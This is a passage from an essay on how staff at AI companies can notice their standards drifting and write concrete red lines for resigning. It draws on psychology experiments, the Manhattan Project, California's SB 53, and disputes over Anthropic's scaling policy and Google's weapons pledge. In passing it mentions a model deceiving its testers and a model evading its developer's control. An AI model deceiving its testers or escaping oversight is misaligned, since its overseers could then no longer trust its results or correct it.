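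The widening is also weaker in realistic tasks. Caruso and colleagues report that it was slight when people classified skin lesions and did not reliably appear when people looked for road hazards. It did not appear in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a 2025 study in which experts and novices looked for cancerous blood cells.

Levari's result could apply to an AI company during a calm year. An employee who joined to watch for serious breaches sees none and rarely finds out whether their smaller worries were justified. They may start to treat a late safety report or a manager's careless remark as a breach. They might then resign over something trivial, or object so often that colleagues stop listening before anything serious happens.

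If colleagues instead assure an employee each time that the worry was unfounded, the employee may become slow to recognise a real breach. Such assurances are less reliable than an experimenter's feedback, because the colleagues could be wrong, and a company can skip a precaution many times before anyone learns whether it mattered.

People judge a company's conduct against what they have seen there recently. They may become more lenient as its conduct worsens and stricter as it improves, so feeling that something is "worse than usual" is a poor guide to whether it is bad enough to leave over.

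### Frogboiled or better informed

Critics of working at AI companies worry that money, prestige and colleagues' opinions will "frogboil" safety-minded employees. The word comes from the false story that a frog in slowly heated water won't jump out. Someone who depends on a very high salary and whose friends all work at the company has more to lose by concluding that it has gone wrong. Some people therefore advise living well below that salary and keeping friends outside the company.

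A commenter on Holly Elmore's post suspected that nearly everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them. That can't be true of everyone, because the total influence people exert on each other equals the total they receive.

People inside the company can reply that they changed their minds because they learned something. They have seen test results, watched safeguards work or fail, and found out which promises managers keep. Someone who joined thinking every release was reckless may discover that the company had delayed two for safety reasons it never made public. It would be strange to expect someone with much more evidence to keep the same opinion.

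If employees who stay at an AI company become less worried, that proves very little about whether their standards have drifted, because they may have learned something that reassured them. Suppose 100 worried people join, and two years of honest observation make 50 of them more worried and 50 less. If the 50 who are more worried leave, an outsider who interviews the rest will find that all of them are calmer than when they joined. The interviews would give the same result if working at the company had gradually lowered their standards instead.

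Staying doesn't always make people calmer about AI itself either, judging by Samuel Marks's remark that concern at Anthropic rises with seniority. But people can keep a belief and still come to tolerate things they once wouldn't have, as Thomson's doubters did. In an experiment with 79 people, Reeck and Ariely found that those who ended up continuously cheating rated their own conduct as less ethical than other participants rated theirs. Both groups judged such cheating about equally wrong when the researchers described it in general terms. An employee who still voices strong concern about AI risk may therefore have become willing to accept much more than before.

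### Telling learning from drift

An employee can check for drift by asking whether the person they were when they joined would agree with them now if shown the same evidence. They can write that earlier self a page containing only what they have learned since. Reading "Outside testers spent a month trying to get weapons advice from the model and failed" should change the earlier self's mind to some extent, but reading "Everyone here has got used to it" should not.

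The weakness of this test is that the employee has to answer for their earlier self, and may imagine someone who is easy to persuade. A note written in the first week or a friend from that time is harder to argue with, although confidentiality limits what the employee can show the friend.

People can also look at which way their opinions have moved. Someone who thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a company is reckless might expect that after a year inside they will think it is either 60 or 20 percent. For 40 percent to be the right figure today, those two outcomes must be equally likely. If they can already predict that they will be at 20 percent in a year whatever they see, the fall will come from drift and not from anything they learn. An employee who has changed their mind on ten separate questions, always in the employer's favour, should be suspicious. If each change were equally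 likely to go either way, that would happen only about once in a thousand times. A well-run company could produce the same record, but the employee should then be able to say what it did well on most of the ten questions.

To avoid comparing only with last month, an employee can list every relevant change since they joined and ask whether they would accept all of them if the company announced them today. They can also ask whether they would take a job at a rival that already behaves this way. The list should include their reasons for joining, which can disappear while the work continues, as happened to many Manhattan Project scientists when Germany was defeated.

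The order of events is informative too. If someone thought a safety test was essential until the week the company skipped it, and found the arguments against the test convincing only afterwards, the decision probably came before the reasons. People tend to misremember this order, so a dated record helps. In Reeck and Ariely's experiment with 79 people, half saw a running count of their own answers and the rest saw a running total of their earnings. Ten percent of those who saw their answers ended up cheating continuously, compared with 45 percent of those who saw their earnings. The experiment was very different from a career in AI, but it takes almost no effort to keep a list of what one objected to and what one did next.

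Growing trust in colleagues is the hardest change to classify as learning or drift. Insiders can learn which colleagues stay careful under pressure. Outsiders lack this knowledge, and it is hard to explain in writing to an earlier self. But insiders would also come to trust their colleagues if their own standards were gradually slipping. One partial check is to ask what those colleagues did the last time a safety test threatened to delay a launch.

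## Writing a red line that works

A dated note can show an employee that their standards have moved, but it doesn't commit them to act. A personal red line does, if it makes clear when the company has crossed it and what the employee must do next. "I will leave if the company stops taking safety seriously" makes neither clear. Companies rarely stop taking safety seriously on a particular day, and an employee who wants to stay can usually point to a safety team that is still working.

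### The parts of a line

Suppose an employee writes, "If the company cancels the outside safety tests it has promised for its next model, I will resign within three weeks."

The triggering event is the cancellation, and the tripwire is the evidence that would reveal it, such as a safety report that names no outside testers or a tester who says the company never gave them access. Even a well-defined event can leave no trace that an employee could find, so the evidence is worth writing down separately.

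The employee also has to be able to see that evidence in time. Someone who arranges the tests would see it within a day, while an engineer who works on the chatbot's voice might find out only when the safety report came out, or never.

The action here is to resign, though the sentence doesn't specify whether publicly. The deadline matters because without one the employee can spend years on the point of leaving, as Thomson and the other doubters did over Vietnam. The sentence also leaves out who else knows about the line. If nobody does, the employee can privately rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient.

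Waiting can also fail because of how the red line is worded. For the plan to work, the red line must cover the breach that happens, the employee must see the evidence, and they must then leave. If each of these has an 80 percent chance, the chance of all three is 51 percent, well below the 66 percent that made waiting worthwhile in the earlier example. At 90 percent each, it is 73 percent.

### Lines drawn from reasons for joining

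People usually know why they took a job, and they can base a red line on that reason. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using one. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked but stayed. When it became evident late that year that the Germans had given up their own bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

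Rotblat could not see for himself whether Germany had abandoned its bomb project. He depended on what Allied intelligence had found out and how much of it reached Los Alamos, the laboratory where he worked. In a passage quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, a book about his life, he says the Germans had abandoned the work long before he heard. He had already suspected that they could not be close, because the Americans were taking so long, but he could not rule out a shortcut. Anyone whose red line depends on secret information should ask who would learn it first and how it would reach them.

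His departure was also of no use to anyone else at the time. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that its details were invented, but the chief still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. A box with all his papers then disappeared on a train to New York. Because his colleagues didn't know he was acting on a red line, they had no chance to consider doing the same.

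Rotblat gathered from conversations before and after he left why others with similar motives had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right, and these scientists thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Some put the debate off until the end of the war with Japan, by which time the United States had used the bomb twice. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers.

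Richard Feynman, another physicist on the project, had joined for much the same reason. In *Los Alamos From Below*, he describes refusing a colleague's invitation to join, going back to his thesis for about three minutes, and then pacing the floor thinking about Hitler with an atomic bomb. He went to the meeting that afternoon. In the 1981 BBC Horizon interview *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*, he said that what he did wrong, which he called immoral, was "not to remember the reason that I said I was doing it". When Germany was defeated, he did not think to reconsider.

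Feynman had much better evidence than Rotblat that Germany would not get the bomb, since its surrender in May 1945 was front-page news. But he didn't connect that news to his own job. If he had written himself a note the day he joined, to think again once Germany could no longer get the bomb, he would have made the connection, though he might still have stayed. Both stories are also memories from decades later, and the men differed in other ways. Rotblat, by his own account, had been unhappy about the work from the start.

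An AI employee can treat a reason for joining in the same way. Someone who chose a company because it was more careful than its rivals can list the precautions its rivals don't take, and reconsider staying if none are left. Someone who joined to do research that needs the newest models can reconsider if they lose access to those models or if outside researchers gain the same access. Someone who hoped to influence decisions can record each attempt and its result, and set a date to review the record. Most of these work better as yellow lines than red ones, because the person may have found a good new reason to stay.

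### Hard or soft, yellow or red, private or public

A red line can be hard, meaning that a stated event triggers it, or soft, meaning that the person's own judgement does. A hard line leaves less room to talk oneself out of leaving, but it covers only the events its author thought of. If the line is about *releasing* an unsafe model, the company could use that model internally for six months without crossing it. A soft line such as "I will leave if I no longer trust management to act on bad test results" covers both release and internal use, but it relies on the person's judgement, which can drift over time.

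Holden Karnofsky gave some reasons for doubting hard lines when an interviewer asked what he would do if he ran an AI company. He did not think he could name a test result that would make him stop. He would want no part in the work if an AI could do unlimited harm and there were concrete signs that it meant to. If it was unclear whether the AI was dangerous, he would want to know what a pause could achieve, which he called an inherently difficult political judgement.

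An employee has the same difficulty, but does not need one rule for every case. They can write hard red lines for the few acts they are already sure about and yellow lines for the unclear cases. A yellow line needs as much detail as a red one, because one uneasy evening could count as keeping a promise to "reconsider." The employee can more easily tell whether they have kept a specific commitment, such as "I will take a week's leave, write down the case for going, show it to two people who don't work here, and decide by the following Monday."

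If an employee publishes a line, other people can hold them to it, as Clare Short discovered, and managers know in advance which decisions would lead to a resignation. But managers also learn exactly how far they can go. A manager who knows that someone will resign over a skipped test might move that person off testing. A private line avoids this, but it can't deter anyone. So it probably makes sense to publish lines about acts that will be visible anyway, such as signing a contract, and to be more discreet about lines that depend on access a manager could take away. At least one Anthropic employee has published a list of red lines. An employee who wants to keep a line from the company can still give a dated copy to a friend or a lawyer.

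### Experiments on binding oneself

In *Factors Affecting Withdrawal from an Escalating Conflict* (1979), Joel Brockner, Myril Shaw and Jeffrey Rubin gave people a small stake that they could keep spending in the hope of winning a larger prize. Some participants announced a spending limit beforehand, some set one privately, and some set none. Announcing a limit tended to restrain people more than setting one privately. People also spent less when they had to act to continue than when they had to act to stop.

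Employees stay in a job by default, and their salary and share vesting continue until they act to leave. They could partly reverse this default by deciding that they will leave at the end of each year unless they deliberately choose to stay.

In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw had students run an imaginary beer company. The students chose one of two products to back, learned that it had sold badly, and then divided more marketing money between the two. Those who had set minimum targets in advance put less into the failing product.

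*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) reports an experiment in which senior executives decided whether to abandon a failing product. Rules fixed in advance made little difference when the executives wrote the rules themselves. The best remedies were a fixed rule they had not written and, slightly better, handing the decision to someone new. No remedy completely removed the bias toward continuing. Perhaps people write lenient rules for themselves, or feel free to amend them. Either way, an employee may do better to borrow wording from another source, such as the company's safety framework, and to let a friend decide whether the company has crossed the line.

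Even a rule set by someone else can backfire when the result narrowly misses it. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) gave 128 business students a case about a company that makes car valves. Half were told that a new product had to hold at least 25 percent of its market. After two years the product held 23.75 percent, so the rule required them to stop. But the students with the rule were more likely to continue than those without one. They rated the product's performance as less bad (4.17 compared with 5.03 on a nine-point scale) and thought the goal more attainable. Putting someone new in charge did not prevent this. Liang suggests that the students came to treat the minimum as a target, and that people try harder when a target is close.

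If a company launches with nine of ten promised safeguards working, its staff may well feel that it has nearly kept its safety promise. An employee who would consider this a breach should say so in the red line in advance.

*Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action* (Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen, 2007) reports the experiment closest to the choice between red and yellow lines. At the University of Hamburg, 183 people took a general knowledge test. Each chose one of three answering strategies and explained to the experimenter in writing why it suited them, a step known to make people cling to a choice. Some then spent about ten seconds repeating a sentence to themselves. After 20 screens of questions, participants learned that their score on the first ten had been mediocre. The later screens had shown them doing either much worse or much better. They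 could then keep their strategy or switch.

| What people told themselves | Switched, if later results were worse | Switched, if later results were better |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | 32% |
| "I will only work with the best strategy!" | 39% | 36% |
| The same, plus a plan to switch after disappointing feedback | 58% | 57% |
| The same, plus a plan to think about how things had been going | 70% | 35% |

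The second row is the experiment's equivalent of "I will leave if the company stops taking safety seriously", and it made almost no difference. A plan to switch, which works like a red line, raised switching by about 20 percentage points regardless of the recent news. A plan to think works like a yellow line, and people who had one took the recent news into account. This helps if the news is informative. But a company that has just broken a promise may announce a new safety team the following week, and someone with only a yellow line could give the announcement too much weight.

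The simpler plan also works better when people are rushed. In a second experiment, 48 people imagined commuting by a method that kept making them late, and rated how likely they were to change it on a scale from 1 to 7. With a plan to switch, the average was 4.5 when they had plenty of time and 6.7 when they had five and a half seconds to answer. With a plan to think, the averages were 4.6 with plenty of time and 4.1 when rushed, a difference that could easily be chance. An employee who learns of a breach two days before a launch may not have time for the careful thought a yellow line requires.

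The groups were so small that the difference between 58 and 39 percent in the first experiment is about four people. The strategies had no real effect on anyone's score, so the result shows that plans make people switch, but not that switching was wise. In an earlier pilot study by the same team, people with a plan to switch were no more dissatisfied with their strategy than anyone else, yet more of them gave it up. The plan seems to have helped them act on an opinion that the others shared. An employee who still holds their old beliefs but has grown used to ignoring them needs the same kind of help.

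The newest meta-analysis of such plans pools 642 tests and finds that they help with thoughts, feelings and behaviour, with effects of 0.27 to 0.66 standard deviations. This means the average person with a plan does better than about 61 to 75 percent of people without one. Plans worked better when people put them in "if this happens, then I will do that" form, cared a lot about the goal and rehearsed the plan. So an employee should probably reread their red lines before every major launch.

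People can also use money to hold themselves to a commitment. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account. Smokers who accepted deposited money for six months and then took a urine test. They got the money back if they passed, and it went to charity if they failed. Only 11 percent of those offered the account accepted, but the whole group, including those who declined, was 3 percentage points more likely to pass than a comparison group. The difference remained in a surprise test at 12 months. If the offer affected only those who accepted, roughly a quarter of them quit because of it.

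An AI company's pay has the opposite effect, because the employee loses money by keeping the promise. Few people could set aside a deposit large enough to outweigh several million dollars of unvested shares. Living well below the salary is more practical and makes the lost pay easier to bear. Promising the shares to charity is only a limited help, because the employee may then feel that leaving would take money from a good cause. Donation matching can increase the amount at stake. One Anthropic employee said in a forum discussion that the company matches donated shares three to one for relatively early staff, on up to half of what they hold.

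None of these experiments involved a career. The spending game and the quiz were over quickly, the beer and valve companies were imaginary, and changing strategy took one click. Smoking is the closest case, with real money, a year of follow-up and a test nobody could argue with. Even so, an employee has to act once rather than resist every day, has to give up much more than a smoker does, and works among colleagues with sensible-sounding reasons for staying. The effects on resignation are probably smaller.

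A good red line could make waiting slightly better than leaving now, but only if it improved follow-through on resigning about as much as in the quiz. In the earlier example, an employee with a 50% chance of leaving after a breach should have left at once, because waiting was worth 8.6 and leaving now was worth 10. If a written line raised that chance by 20 percentage points, the increase seen in the quiz, waiting would be worth 10.4. If it raised the chance by only 10 points, waiting would be worth 9.5, and the employee should still leave now.

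### Proposals for people at AI companies

Nobody seems to have tried any of this systematically on AI staff, though several people have suggested it. Jason, the commenter who proposed public yellow and red lines, also wanted staff to plan how they would check, as objectively as possible, whether the company was changing their views. Jason accepted that there might be no technique that works.

A critic of Anthropic asked its employees whether they could "pre-register" the kind of evidence that would make them leave. Scientists pre-register a study by recording their methods and predictions before they see the data, so that they can't change them to fit. The critic also asked what circumstances would make staff regret having made the company's models more capable, and how they would find out if those circumstances arose. These questions are useful when bad news arrives gradually. An employee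 could write, for example, that they will leave if the company still can't reliably detect a model deceiving its testers by the time it trains the next one. But evidence is only one part of a red line, and someone can pre-register it without promising to act by any date.

The Anthropic researcher at the party objected that people would just copy a standard red line. In response, lovkush suggested that employees instead publish a short post every six months saying they had weighed the risks and benefits and decided to stay or leave. People could copy that too, but lovkush thought most would be unwilling to post it without having done the thinking, whereas someone might honestly publish a red line and later change their mind.

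The experiments give some support to both sides. A six-monthly statement requires employees to actively choose to stay, and players in Brockner's game spent less when they had to actively choose to continue. But employees also have to endorse their choice in public, and Henderson's team used written justification because it makes people reluctant to switch. Each new "I have decided to stay" adds to the record an employee has to defend. The statement would do less harm, and be harder to copy from the previous one, if employees had to list what had changed since then and whether the company had crossed any of their lines.

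By the end of the party, the idea had become a private conversation every six months. The researcher at first imagined an inquisition by a room full of safety people. lovkush instead offered a one-to-one talk on the researcher's own terms, which they could end at any time, to understand their views and not to change them. The researcher started to ask how lovkush would like such a talk about the big things in life, but stopped halfway because they could both see that it would be useful. A conversation is harder to turn into box-ticking than a statement because the other person can ask follow-up questions, but someone has to schedule it, and the two parted without exchanging contact details.

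### Steps before resigning, and what the law protects

A red line can include steps to take before resigning. The employee may have misunderstood, so the sensible first step is usually to ask the person responsible what happened. If the answer is unsatisfactory, they can raise the matter in writing with someone senior enough to fix it. They can also refuse to work on the launch or project in question while continuing with the rest of their job, or report the company to the authorities. In some cases, the law forbids the employer to punish them for reporting it.

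California's SB 53, a frontier AI law in force since January 2026, protects employees who report safety concerns if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Companies may not prevent or punish reports by these employees to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or another covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control.

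SB 53 also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A covered employee can therefore report a breach of the framework, which is a good reason to base a red line on the framework.

Many of the people who have resigned over AI would have got little from SB 53. Jacob Coxon worked on pre-training, which probably did not make him a covered employee. Alex Turner objected to a military contract and Zoë Hitzig to advertising, and neither complaint fits easily under catastrophic risk. The law also does not cover contractors, and it does not protect posts on X or interviews with journalists. California's general whistleblower law is broader in some ways. It protects employees in any job who report to a government agency or a manager what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, or who refuse to take part in one. It might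 therefore help a researcher like Coxon if the company had broken its framework, but not if the complaint was that the whole industry is racing. Staff in London would need advice on British law.

These rules affect the order of steps. An employee who reports first, while still in the job, has legal protection when the company could do them most harm, and can later say that they used the proper channels. SB 53 doesn't protect an employee for starting with a public post, and the post may break a confidentiality agreement. Anyone planning to report or post should talk to a lawyer before the company crosses the red line, when there is no hurry.

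Taking steps before resigning can also become a way to put off leaving. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the person who reported every month, so an employee who waits for the outcome could wait several months. Each step needs its own time limit, and the final deadline should not move because an earlier step is unfinished.

### From a vague line to a usable one

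Suppose a safety tester has written, "I will leave if the company stops taking safety seriously." To improve this red line, the tester can describe the situation they had in mind. If they pictured managers launching a dangerous model with unfinished safeguards because a rival was about to launch one, they can borrow wording from the company's safety framework, which already describes that situation.

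| Part | What the tester writes |
|---|---|
| Event | The company offers a model to customers after its own tests put the model over a threshold in the framework, as the framework stood on 1 December 2026, and at least one safeguard required for that threshold is not working on launch day. |
| Evidence | The internal test results, and written confirmation of each safeguard from the team that built it. If nobody will confirm a safeguard within three days, it counts as not working. |
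| Access | I see both through my present job. If I lose access to either, I have crossed a yellow line and must decide within two weeks whether to stay. |
| Action | Ask on day 1. Write to the head of safety on day 4 and stop work on the launch. Report to the attorney general by day 10. Resign and say publicly why. |
| Deadline | Day 21, unless the company has withdrawn the model by then. |
| Who knows | My sister and a lawyer have dated copies. My sister calls me after every launch. |

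The tester fixed the version of the framework because the company could otherwise avoid a breach by revising it to weaken the promise a week before launch. Some revisions are sensible, so the tester might make any weakening of the framework a separate yellow line. The phrase "at least one safeguard" covers cases where the company falls just short of its commitment. The three-day rule stops a manager from keeping the question open by not answering it.

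The sister takes the role of the new decision maker, who did best in the experiment with executives. She can't see confidential test results, so she asks the tester a yes-or-no question that won't reveal any: "Did they launch with everything in place?" If the answer is no, she holds the tester to day 21. She needs to be someone the tester would find it hard to lie to and who preferably doesn't own shares in the company.

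This line is much narrower than the sentence it replaced, so it would not cover a company that used the unsafe model only internally, or one that cut its safety team by half. The tester can add a hard line for internal use and a yellow line for the cuts, but 20 lines would be hard to remember and easy to trade off against one another. The tester could keep the original sentence at the end of the list as a soft line that the sister can also invoke.

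Before relying on the wording, the tester can describe a few invented launches to the sister and the lawyer and ask each separately whether the company has crossed the line. In one example, the company gives the model to 50 selected businesses as a "preview". If the sister thinks these businesses are customers and the lawyer doesn't, the tester should settle what "customers" means before a real launch depends on it.

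## Red lines put to the test at AI companies

Some people at AI companies have published their red lines, and events have since tested a few of them. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, posted a sample of the things that would make him quit. He had written some down before he joined and others as new topics came up. Several leaders of Google DeepMind signed a public pledge in 2018 against weapons that pick and attack targets without human control. Both companies later changed their own promises, and people disagreed about whether they had crossed a line.

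### Four reasons to leave Anthropic

Hatfield-Dodds would leave if any of these things happened:

- He came to think that Anthropic was, on balance, bad for the world.
- The company abolished its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with the power to appoint most of the board, without a good replacement.
- The company severely or wilfully violated its Responsible Scaling Policy, or misled the public about it.
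- He lost trust in the integrity of its leaders.

He described some of his lines as hard and others as soft, and he preferred not to publish the full list or its exact wording. He had also decided not to count his pay, or the money he had pledged to charity, as a reason to stay or keep quiet. That rules out two of the most tempting reasons for staying, though it doesn't specify when he should leave.

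One reader soon noticed that "severe or wilful" in the third line could apply only to violating the policy, or also to misleading the public. The reader thought Anthropic had somewhat wilfully left a convenient misunderstanding of the policy uncorrected, but did not consider this severe. On the first reading, any misleading of the public counts, so the company had already crossed the line if the reader was right about the facts. On the second, whether it had depends on how deliberate its silence was.

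### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

A much larger test came when Anthropic rewrote the policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set out what the company would do if a model became dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards before they were ready. Anthropic would first look for temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it found none, it would withdraw the model from customers and offer a weaker one. If the danger was theft, it would delete the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable. Anthropic expected to need these stronger steps only rarely.

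Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations if other companies don't. It kept its existing safeguards, such as filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, points out that Anthropic reduced protection against theft by governments to a recommendation and dropped its commitment to pause.

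Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead in building a "highly capable" model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. If all its serious competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers the situation that worries many people most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In April, Anthropic revised its policy to state explicitly that it remains free to pause in other cases, and by July the policy said that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

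In exchange, the company took on new reporting duties. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must cover some models that only its own staff can use. It also publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals and grades its progress on them.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It had found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are usually available by the time such a trial ends. Governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to build some of the later safeguards alone. Anthropic also argued that if it stopped while careless companies carried on, those companies would set the pace, though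 it acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also report that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. A more critical essay, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

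### Whether an amendment can cross the line

Hatfield-Dodds did not resign over version 3 of the policy, and a critic asked him why it was not a wilful violation. The critic could not see what would cross his line if Anthropic could drop the central promise without crossing it, unless he decided that the company was bad overall, in which case mentioning the policy added nothing to his list.

He replied that "updating and violating a policy are completely different actions", and gave five examples of what he would count as a serious or wilful violation:

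- going ahead because other companies' models are just as risky, without the approval that the policy requires from the board and the trust
- breaking the promise to delay when Anthropic is in the lead
- knowingly putting misleading content in a risk report
- hiding too much of a report from its outside reviewers
- retaliating against an employee who reports a violation.

He also denied that Anthropic had treated the amendment process as a formality because the old policy had become too burdensome. He objected to version 2 because he thought following it would not have led to good outcomes. Governments had mostly done less about catastrophic risk than he had hoped in 2023 and 2024, and several competitors had made only minimal safety commitments. A bad amendment might have crossed one of his soft lines by making him think that the company was harmful or its leaders untrustworthy, but he thought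 this amendment was good.

Another critic focused on the second half of the line, about misleading the public. This critic guessed that most people had understood the policy to mean "we won't do this", without the condition "unless we publicly change our mind first", and argued that Anthropic could easily have corrected them. In the critic's view, Hatfield-Dodds therefore had to accept that the company had crossed his line, show that the public had understood the promise correctly, or deny that Anthropic had ever implied the promise was permanent.

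The policy had always allowed for revision. Williams and Freund found a footnote in version 2 that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. They also say the company gave the impression that its commitment to pause was binding and failed to correct it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get that impression. One forum user recalled that people who had warned that Anthropic would use its freedom to revise the policy were often dismissed or insulted.

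Hatfield-Dodds seems to be right that Anthropic did not violate its policy, since it followed its own procedure for changing it. His critics have a better case that the company misled the public, though that depends on what it knew about the misunderstanding and how hard it should have tried to correct it.

His reading of "violation" is natural but makes the red line much weaker, because the company can change the policy. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can propose a change, and the board can approve it after consulting the trust. Suppose an employee would resign over 80 percent of breaches, but there is a one in four chance that the company will amend the promise before doing what it used to forbid. If the red line covers only violations of the policy in force at the time, the employee will resign 60 percent of the time, which is below the 66 percent that made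 waiting worthwhile in the earlier example. A resignation after such an amendment would also persuade fewer people, because the company could point to a published policy that allowed what it did.

The safety tester dealt with this by specifying a version of the framework, but that would have helped only partly here. Anthropic had never defined the safeguards that version 2.2 would require for its most dangerous models. An employee who held the company to that version could have said that such a model needed stronger safeguards, but not whether particular safeguards were strong enough.

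The argument did make the red line more precise, because other people can now hold Hatfield-Dodds to his five examples. But one of them depends on Anthropic's promise to delay when in the lead, which applies only to a "highly capable" model. In February, that meant a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic reworded the definition in April and again in July, when it explained that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if it was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. An employee relying on this promise would need to know which wording applies and who decides whether the company is in the lead.

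### The pledge at Google

More than 5,000 people have signed the 2018 pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, and Demis Hassabis, his co-founder Shane Legg, and Jeff Dean signed as individuals. Google published its AI Principles the same year. Under the heading "Applications we will not pursue", it ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. According to *Why I left Google DeepMind*, these principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract that year.

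On 4 February 2025 Google removed both prohibitions from its principles, so it did not break any ban in them when it signed the Pentagon contract that led Alex Turner to resign in 2026. But each person who signed the pledge had also made it personally, and Google's change did not alter what they had promised.

Turner thinks a signer who still worked at Google after the contract had three honest options: explain publicly how staying was consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer held it and why, or quit. He does not think it honest to keep the credit for signing while saying nothing.

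A signer who wanted to explain could have cited the contract's wording against autonomous weapons. Google had also withdrawn in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg News referred to an internal ethics review. The signer could argue that Google still turns down weapons work when it recognizes it, and that failing to prohibit a use is different from supporting it.

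Turner answers that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". He considers the contract's wording non-binding. When one reader suggested that Google might sign and then quietly stall, he pointed out that the contract requires the company to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. The drone contest is good evidence that Google can refuse a project with an obvious purpose, but not much evidence that it can refuse particular uses of a general-purpose model, which it may never learn about.

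In an interview, Hassabis said that the world had become much more dangerous, that democratic values might not win, and that companies needed to work with governments. A signer could reasonably have changed their mind about military AI for those reasons and said so. Instead, Hassabis said that the company's principles had not changed and had always required the benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

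It is less clear that the pledge obliged anyone to quit. Turner thought it logically did, because an employee who keeps improving a model for such a customer is supporting whatever the customer does with it. But the pledge doesn't mention employers or resignation, and in 2018 few signers were probably thinking of a chatbot that could also help choose targets. It also lacks the tripwire, action and deadline that a usable red line needs. Turner's demand for a public explanation is easier to accept, since the signers made their promise in public.

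Dean had repeated his pledge on social media, and he stayed when Google signed. By early August he had left after 27 years, although Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, held several meetings to persuade him and his colleagues to stay. Turner added a note to his essay saying that Dean had honoured his pledge by leaving. That is true in the sense that Dean no longer worked for a company with that contract. But there is no public evidence that the contract was a reason he left, so his case can't be counted as a success or a failure in estimating how often such pledges hold.

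### How a line can fail without an open breach

A company can narrow a safety promise just before it has to keep it. In May 2025, shortly before first putting its third level of safeguards into effect, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees with regular access to a model's weights. The company argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting around a model's protections, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. That may be correct, but an employee whose red line was "the company launches without the promised security" would then have been relying on a weaker promise.

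Even when the promise stays the same, nobody may be able to say whether the company has broken it. Version 2.2 set a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that they no longer helped settle the question, so the company asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model could replace such a researcher after three months of work on the tools around it. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic went back to the last five, some of whose other answers seemed inconsistent, and found that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported the final count as zero out of 16.

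A critic objected that the company had questioned only the people who gave the inconvenient answer. Checking inconsistent replies is sensible, but rechecking only the yes votes can only lower their count. Anthropic (2026) decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3 of its policy replaced the threshold. In March the company published a procedure that lets employees ask informally whether something might violate the policy. This could help someone unsure about a red line, though the answer would still come from the company.

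Sometimes the evidence exists but the employee can't see it. Under version 3.0, all Anthropic staff with regular clearance could read the complete risk reports. Since July, the company has had to show the complete reports to at least 200 employees and lightly edited ones to the rest. It understandably wanted to protect very sensitive information as it grew. But an employee who sees only the edited reports would find it hard to tell whether the company had hidden too much from the public or left out something that changed the conclusion.

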